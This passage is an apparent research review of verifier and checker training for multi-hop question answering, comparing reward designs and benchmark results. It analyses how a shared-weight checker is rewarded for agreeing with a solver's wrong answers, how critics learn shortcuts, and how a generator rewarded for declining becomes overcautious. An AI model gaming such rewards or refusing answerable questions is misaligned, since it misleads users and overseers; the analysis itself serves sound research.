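The reward measures agreement, which is only a proxy for whether the passages support the answer. The next table applies the reward to the last hop of the Mingus question. The passages give the figure 7,531 in the first four cases and no figure in the last.

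| Solver | Checker | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|
| 7,531 | 7,531 | 0 |
| 7,531 | 10,611 | −1 |
| 10,611 | 7,531 | −1 |
| 10,611 | 10,611 | 0 |
| 10,611 | "Cannot answer" | −1 |

In the third and fifth cases, the checker checks correctly but still gets the penalty. In the fourth, both roles make the same mistake and get the full reward. The checker therefore has no direct incentive to catch errors, and it gets more reward by giving the number the solver probably gave.

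Blind checking makes the solver and checker less likely to agree on a wrong number, because the checker can't copy a number it hasn't seen. Independent misreadings rarely produce the same wrong number, so the easiest way for the two to agree is usually to read the passage correctly. But they share weights, so both might confuse similar names or recall the same figure from earlier training.

Majority voting can make an error shared by the solver and the checker harder to detect. Suppose the checker votes five times, each time giving either the right number or the same wrong one. If it gives the wrong number in 20% of attempts, the majority will be wrong only 6% of the time. If it does so in 60% of attempts, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time, so voting makes a false match more likely when the solver has made the same mistake.

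Li and colleagues don't report how often the solver and checker agreed on a wrong number. People or an unrelated model could measure this by checking a sample of matching answers at several points in training. If the share of these answers that were wrong rose while the reward improved, the solver and checker would be learning to make the same errors.

### Anchoring the reward to known answers

Other systems use reference answers in training to avoid rewarding agreement on a wrong answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a simple version in which one model learns both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. A program labels each solution by comparing it with the reference, and the model earns a reward when its judgment matches the label, so correctly rejecting a solution is rewarded rather than penalized. For multi-hop questions,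 however, a label based only on the final answer would also teach the model to approve correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-R2*, use reference answers less directly. A solver searches Wikipedia and writes a reasoning chain. The same model, with different prompts, then acts as a refiner that accepts or rejects the whole chain. If it rejects the chain, it chooses the step where the reasoning first went wrong, and the solver writes a new ending from there. The reward is

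*R* = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + share of retrieved passages that are useful).

An outside judge decides which passages are useful. Useful passages add to the reward only when the answer is correct, so the solver can't earn reward by collecting good evidence alone. GRPO then trains the solver's text and the refiner's decisions together.

He and colleagues show that the refiner's benefit has two parts:

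gain = Cov(*a*, *K* − *W*) + (1 − average *a*) × (average *W* − average *K*).

For each chain, *a* is the probability that the refiner accepts it, *K* is the reward for keeping it, and *W* is the expected reward for rewriting it. The covariance (Cov) is high when the refiner tends to accept the chains that are better left alone. The second part is the gain from rewriting chains without skill in choosing which ones to rewrite.

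For example, suppose half the chains are correct and the reward counts only correctness. The refiner accepts 90% of correct chains and 40% of wrong ones, and rewrites the rest. A rewrite is correct 80% of the time if the original was correct and 30% of the time if it was wrong. Accuracy rises from 50% to 58%. Rewriting the same number of chains at random would add 1.75 points, so the other 6.25 come from selecting which chains to rewrite.

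In the experiments, adding the refiner helped much more than training it did. The table gives average exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle (a small set of two-hop questions).

| Solver | Answer reward only | With refiner | With refiner and passage reward | With refiner's decisions trained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.4 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 36.3 |
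| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.8 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

The last step added 0.2 to 1.2 points, compared with 3.9 to 4.9 for the refiner. The 32-billion-parameter solver did about as well without joint training or the passage reward if the refiner could revise each chain up to four times during training. It averaged 50.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 50.8 for the full method with one revision. Joint training may therefore mainly save computation. The full method lengthened each training step by about 5% on average, and the trained solver runs without the refiner.

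### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) divides the work between a searcher, which collects passages, and a generator, which answers from them. The generator also acts as a checker, because it can decline to answer if it judges the evidence insufficient. It checks the evidence as a whole rather than individual claims.

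A program calls the evidence sufficient if the reference answer appears in a retrieved passage. The two roles then earn these rewards:

| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Declines | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Any answer | 0 | 0 |

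Unlike MARCH's checker, the generator gets credit for recognizing bad evidence. The searcher avoids a penalty when it finds good evidence that the generator misuses.

With Qwen3-8B, the system's exact-match scores were 46.6 on HotpotQA, 48.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 22.3 on MuSiQue. Search-R1, a single model trained on answer rewards, scored 45.0, 43.9 and 21.7. Removing the generator's decision to answer or decline from the searcher's reward lowered scores on these benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.4 points.

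This design can make the generator too cautious, which is its version of the shrinking-claims problem. The generator can easily earn a reward by declining when the evidence is insufficient, but it must answer correctly to earn one when the evidence is sufficient. Park and colleagues model this with a difficulty score from 0 to 1 and a threshold above which the generator declines. Suppose the sufficient evidence in training never exceeds a difficulty of 0.6. Raising the threshold above 0.6 would make the generator answer more questions with insufficient evidence and earn no extra reward, so the best threshold is 0.6 or lower.

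Their remedy is to add irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence, which makes the evidence harder to use but leaves it sufficient. With enough of these examples, a generator that declines too readily loses reward. Removing the examples lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 2.6 points, and on 2WikiMultihopQA by 5.3, even though the researchers did not let the generator decline during the test. MARCH could similarly penalize responses that omit numbers needed to answer the question, although that would require some reference for what a complete answer contains.

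Park and colleagues also tested whether the searcher and the generator should share weights. They trained Qwen3-8B with either one shared set of added weights or a separate set for each role. Sharing worked slightly better early in training, but separate sets worked better by the end. Park and colleagues suggest that the two tasks eventually interfere with each other. The result may not apply to MARCH, whose solver and checker are more alike than a searcher and a generator, but it is a good reason to test MARCH with separate weights. Separate weights could also make the solver and checker less likely to share misreadings.

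### Adversarial training and training in stages

In adversarial training, one model improves by trying to fool another. *TraceForge* (2026) uses this approach to imitate another model's reasoning, not to answer multi-hop questions. In each of five rounds, a generator writes 5,000 reasoning traces, and a critic tries to tell them from real ones. The traces that fool the critic become training data for the critic, and the rest become rejected examples for the generator.

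The developers first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts for identifying generated traces that gave the generator nothing useful to learn. It still scored well on pairs outside its training set, so an ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the problem. They then made the critic at least as large as the generator. Requiring that size may be too strict for claim checking, where a small verifier can compare a statement with a passage. But a claim checker can also learn shortcuts, such as accepting any claim that shares enough words with its source.

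Training both models together lets the checker learn from the solver's current mistakes. *V₁* (2026) tested this on programming problems with Qwen3-4B. One version learned to verify using solutions the model had just written, and another used solutions written before training began. The first version did better on every benchmark. The older solutions came from a weaker solver, so they probably contained errors that the trained solver no longer made.

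*PRISMA* (2026), a system for multi-hop questions, instead trains its parts in stages. A planner divides the question into sub-questions, and a solver answers them with citations. The developers train these two separately and then freeze their weights. They then use labels from a teacher model to train an inspector to find the remaining errors.

Their argument for freezing rests on the law of total variance. If *G* is the inspector's training signal and Θ is the current state of the planner and solver, then

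Var(*G*) = E[Var(*G* | Θ)] + Var(E[*G* | Θ]).

Here E is an average and Var is a variance. The second term comes from changes in the planner and solver, so it disappears when their weights stop changing. The inspector then learns from a steadier signal. It also trains on the finished solver's errors, which avoids the outdated examples in the *V₁* comparison. However, the solver can't learn from the inspector's verdicts without another round of training.

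## Judging whether the reported gains are real

Most studies of verifiers count correct final answers, including those reached through unsupported steps. Suppose a solver answers 64 of 100 questions correctly but reaches 20 of those answers through unsupported steps, leaving 44 sound ones. With a verifier, it answers 76 correctly. The number of sound answers could have risen to 76, if the verifier eliminated every unsupported chain, or stayed at 44, if the 12 additional correct answers also rest on unsupported steps.

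### Which studies measured the steps

Kwon and colleagues score SAFE's answers and count the errors its verifier detected, but they don't report how many unsupported steps remained in the finished chains. Some probably did, since solvers sometimes ignored correct feedback. Li and colleagues measured whether MARCH's responses kept to the supplied text, but on benchmarks other than the multi-hop questions. *Demystifying Deep Search* reports a score for using evidence, which rose from 15.6 to 23.8 with EvidenceLoop. That score increases when a system that has enough evidence answers correctly, and doesn't measure whether each claim follows from its source.

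Several studies did grade the reasoning steps, including *GRACE*, Liu et al., Nie et al., Hu et al. and Yuan et al. Hu et al. report perhaps the most useful single figure, the share of problems with both a correct answer and a fully verified chain. But most of this grading relied on language models, and some of it used the same check that had guided the solver.

Automatic grading is least reliable on the hardest questions. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* had both GPT-4.1-mini and people sort reasoning chains into seven categories. Depending on the solver, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the human labels on 74% to 93% of chains for 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 47% to 78% for MuSiQue. Choosing among seven categories is harder than deciding whether a step has support, so agreement may be higher on a simple faithfulness check.

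Human grading is practical at this scale. The annotators needed about four minutes per MuSiQue chain, so grading 600 chains would take about 40 hours. With 300 chains from a solver working alone and 300 from the same solver with a verifier, a researcher could usually tell a spurious rate of 30% from one of 20%.

### How often correct answers are spurious

Published rates differ partly because studies count different things. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) cite their 2024 finding that 31% of instances on JEMHopQA, a Japanese multi-hop benchmark, had correct answers but faulty reasoning. One of their examples asks whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980, while the benchmark gives 1951. Both dates are earlier than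 Tarantino's 1994 award, so the model still gets the answer right. Errors like this often don't change the answer to a comparison question.

In the 2025 experiments, the models answered from memory, so "spurious" meant that a supporting fact was false, not that a passage failed to establish it. Ishii and colleagues had the models state each fact as a triple and estimated a confidence for each one. The best resulting score had an ROC-AUC of 0.84, meaning that it would correctly rank a pair of answers, one spurious and one not, 84% of the time. That could help a researcher choose which chains to read first.

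*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* supplied passages to six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MuSiQue, the larger models followed a fully correct chain on 45% to 65% of questions but answered a larger share correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap. The other correct answers were not necessarily all spurious, because a fully correct chain had to have exactly the required number of hops, and one true but irrelevant extra hop disqualified it. The paper concludes that correct answers come almost exclusively from fully correct chains, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1's results. It gives no overall rate of spurious correct answers.

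Mo and colleagues offer a rough estimate for a solver that searches for its own evidence. Their predictor flags hops where the retrieved passages seem to lack the needed fact. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Flagged hops | MuSiQue questions | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 556 | 68.7% | 382 |
| 1 | 868 | 52.9% | 459 |
| 2 | 690 | 44.9% | 310 |
| 3 | 255 | 38.8% | 99 |
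| 4 | 47 | 8.5% | 4 |

About 70% of the correct answers had at least one flagged hop. The true share of unsupported chains is probably much lower, because the predictor misjudges about one hop in five. If it wrongly flagged 20% of supported hops, it would flag at least one hop in about 45% of questions even if every hop were supported. The study also used only one solver, GPT-4.1-mini.

*GRACE* reports that 49.5% of flawed chains end in a correct answer, which is different from the share of correct answers that come from flawed chains.

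A researcher can also remove a fact that the question needs and look for spurious answers, without grading any steps. *NeoQA* (2025) does this with multiple-choice questions about generated news events, where "unanswerable" is one of the options. When only the bridge fact was missing, most errors were answers that would have been correct with the full evidence. In the Mingus question, the equivalent error would be answering 7,531 without the passage on his birthplace. SAFE's solvers similarly answered 44.9% of questions correctly with a gold passage missing.

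The opposite test adds misleading evidence. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) wrote plausible chains of passages that lead to wrong answers, which lowered F1 by up to 45% in relative terms. The models they tested are now old, but the test would suit a verifier well, because one that actually checks each hop should reduce this drop. Kwon and colleagues used only the benchmarks' own distractors.

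### Faults in the benchmarks

A verifier can also lose points for correctly objecting to a benchmark's answer when the passages don't support it. Kwon and colleagues therefore also searched the validation questions for a path from question to answer, and drew SAFE's test questions only from those where they found one.

| Benchmark | Validation questions | Flagged as unverifiable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
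| HotpotQA | 7,345 | 227 | 3.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 12,576 | 901 | 7.2% |
| MuSiQue | 2,412 | 342 | 14.2% |

One flagged question is where the composer of the film *The Private Lives of Elizabeth and Essex* died. The passages identify Erich Wolfgang Korngold and give his year of death, 1957, but not the place, so the expected answer, Hollywood, has to come from memory. Another is where the creator of a Renaissance painting died. The passages name him as Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the expected answer, Mantua, relies on a passage about his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger.

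The filter also rejects good questions, such as one about the home city of the newspaper that sponsors a peace initiative edited by Beena Sarwar. According to the passages, the Jang group sponsors the initiative and the *Daily Jang* is based in Karachi. The model may have failed to connect the two names. Kwon and colleagues give three such examples but no error rate, so the true number of faulty questions could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

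Other studies suggest that MuSiQue has more faults than this. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* discarded 360 of its 1,440 outputs because the supplied text didn't contain the answer. The percentages in its tables fit a smaller loss of 37 of the 240 questions, but 20 of those 37 would be among the 80 MuSiQue questions. Mo and colleagues found that in 27.3% of MuSiQue hops, according to GPT-4.1-mini, the solver lacked the needed fact even though it had retrieved the gold passage. The figure fell to about 9% when they counted only passages retrieved for that particular hop.

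In nearly all the cases behind the 27.3% figure, Mo and colleagues could not find the fact stated anywhere in the collection. However, GPT-4.1-mini was stricter than the human annotators in 12 of their 16 disagreements, so some of these "missing" facts may be ones a person would readily infer.

The filtering doesn't explain SAFE's gain. If the verifier made no difference on the flagged questions, the average gain on the full benchmarks would be about 8.0 points instead of 8.8. Even if it lowered accuracy on the flagged MuSiQue questions by 20 points, the gain on that benchmark would still be about 7 points, down from 11.7.

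Filtering the questions is sensible for a test of grounded reasoning, but it means SAFE's scores can't be compared with results on the full benchmarks. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, selected the test questions, wrote the verifier's training data and judged the answers. Using a second judge doesn't address its role in selecting the questions, but testing on a few hundred unfiltered questions, with answers checked by people, would.

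### Whether the verifier corrects the solver or answers for it

SAFE's verifier gives guidance even after correct steps, and the solver's prompt requires it to prioritize this guidance. Sometimes the guidance contains the missing fact. When a solver gave the wrong location for Lake Eden, the verifier's instruction was to state that the lake is in Alberta, Canada, and to cite Passage 10, so the solver only had to copy it.

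The verifier also had an advantage in planning because it could learn from its training chains how questions from these three benchmarks break down into steps. The solvers had no such training in this experiment.

The results fit the suspicion that the verifier does part of the solving. All five solvers finished between 84% and 86%, and guidance alone did nearly as well as the full feedback. Stronger evidence is that the choice of solver hardly mattered once the verifier gave instructions. In the feedback test, the best and worst of the three solvers were 14.0 points apart with no verifier, 6.4 with diagnosis only, and 0.5 with guidance only.

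The two stronger solvers may show the same pattern on MuSiQue. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose to 76% and GPT-5.4 mini fell to 80%, so both moved toward the 75% to 77% that the smaller solvers reached. With 100 questions, this could easily be chance.

The best reply is that solvers given only the diagnosis had to work out the repairs themselves and still achieved more than half of the full gain.

The reply is only partial, because a diagnosis can also reveal the fact. In the Lake Eden example, the diagnosis included the lake's location in Alberta, as given in Passage 10. But it is hard to explain why a claim contradicts a passage without saying what the passage contains, and a human checker would do the same. It seems fair to credit SAFE with some real correction, and to leave open how much of the remaining gain comes from the verifier solving the problem itself.

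Someone who only wants more correct answers from a small model may not care whether the verifier helps by catching the solver's mistakes or by planning its reasoning. The difference matters a great deal when the solver is better than the verifier, because such a solver could still benefit from having its mistakes caught but would gain little from the verifier's planning.

The existing outputs could provide more evidence. If the verifier determines the answers, different solvers should get the same questions wrong when they use it. Some questions are hard for every model, so this overlap is evidence only if it is larger than the overlap without the verifier.

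### Controls that would settle it

The most direct control is to have the trained verifier answer the questions alone. Untrained Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, reached 80.6% without a verifier. If the trained version also reached about 86% by itself, the second model would be adding little, but if it stayed near 80%, the gain would come from the interaction between the two models.

Another control is to train the solver on the same data as the verifier. Kwon and colleagues produced about 3,900 valid examples, which could teach a solver to write better chains. This matters because training on these benchmarks can have a large effect without any verifier. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, most of the improvement came from rewards that a program could calculate.

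A fair comparison would also give the solver alone as many model calls as the full system uses, usually by taking a majority vote over several reasoning chains. SAFE averages fewer than 15 calls per question, so if the solver can write a whole chain in one call, the vote could use 13 or 14 chains.

Whether voting would match SAFE depends on how consistent the solver's errors are. If each attempt at any question has a 64% chance of being right, and the solver otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote over 13 attempts would be right about 85% of the time. But if the solver always gets the same 64% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting leaves accuracy at 64%. Multi-hop solvers probably fall between these extremes, because some misreadings recur and others don't.

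The same question applies to EvidenceLoop, because its main comparison sets several parallel solvers against a single run of the base model. In a separate test in *Demystifying Deep Search*, using three parallel solvers instead of one, with two rounds in both cases, raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 56%. That seven-point gain is larger than the full system's five-point lead over DeepSeek-R1, so extra attempts could account for much of the lead.

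Mo and colleagues use a predictor to choose which hops need better evidence. For those hops, the system retrieves 20 candidate passages and keeps the best three. They also ran an informative control, in which every hop got this treatment. On MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.3% when only flagged hops were treated, and to 60.9% when all were. The predictor therefore halved the number of extra searches but did not make the answers more accurate.

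The predictor's contribution was clearer when passages were added instead of replaced. On three-hop questions, adding passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding them only at hops the predictor flagged raised it by 2.1 points. Without the every-hop comparison, a reader could not have told whether the gain came from the predictor or from the extra search.

### The main studies side by side

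Each row below gives one representative result. The baseline is the most similar system the study reports that lacks the verifier or its reward, and the gain is in points on the same score.

| Study | Solver | Verifier | Test set | Baseline | Gain | Step support measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues (SAFE) | Five models, 4B to 14B | Trained Qwen3-8B | 3,000 filtered questions, three benchmarks | 76.7 judged accuracy | +8.8 | No |
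| Li and colleagues (MARCH) | Llama-3.1-8B with RLHF | Same weights | 1,500 questions, three benchmarks | 51.0 judged accuracy | +6.8 | Not on these questions |
| *Demystifying Deep Search* (EvidenceLoop) | DeepSeek-R1 | Same base model | 200 search questions | 20.0% correct | +5.0 | No |
| Mo and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | DeBERTa-v3-large | 2,417 MuSiQue questions | 51.8 judged accuracy | +8.5 | Evidence for each hop only |
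| Yuan and colleagues (SAVER) | Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | HotpotQA | 38.3 exact match | +5.4 | Yes, by its own audit |
| Liu and colleagues (CRAFT) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MuSiQue | 51.5 exact match | +1.6 | Yes, partly checked by people |
| *GRACE* | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3 | Multi-hop questions | 60.2 F1 | +3.3 | Yes, by two judge models |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | HHEM-2.1 | HotpotQA | 74.0 F1 | +2.5 | On another dataset |

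These rows can't be ranked by gain because their solvers had different training. The last three start from solvers already trained with rewards for correct answers, so their gains measure what a verifier adds after that training. SAFE starts from solvers with no training on these benchmarks, and its gain could shrink if they were trained first, which is another reason to run that control.

The same model can have very different baselines in different tests. Without a verifier, Llama-3.1-8B scores 5.6% on MuSiQue in MARCH's tests and 53.4% in SAFE's, while Qwen3-8B scores 48.0% in MARCH's and 68.7% in SAFE's. Differences in test set-up could therefore affect a score more than a verifier does.

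Comparisons with figures copied from other papers are also less reliable. Li and colleagues compare MARCH's HotpotQA score of about 71% with 64.0% for GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval, but they took the GPT-4o figure from an earlier paper. Comparing results within one study is safer because the questions, passages and judge stay the same.

A gain on a small test can be luck, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. With SAFE, GPT-5.4 mini answered ten more of 300 questions correctly. If the verifier fixed ten answers and spoiled none, chance would be an unlikely explanation (*p* ≈ 0.002), but if it fixed 30 and spoiled 20, the same net gain could easily be luck (*p* ≈ 0.2). These *p*-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed. Mo and colleagues used this test and found their main gains significant, but Kwon and colleagues report only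 the net change for GPT-5.4 mini.

None of the studies in the table tests a separate verifier with today's strongest models as solvers. SAFE comes closest, with trials on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The verifier eliminated 25% and 20% of these models' wrong answers, compared with 38% for the five smaller solvers. GPT-5.4 mini reaches 97% on 2WikiMultihopQA with SAFE, so a test with stronger models would need harder questions to show a measurable gain.
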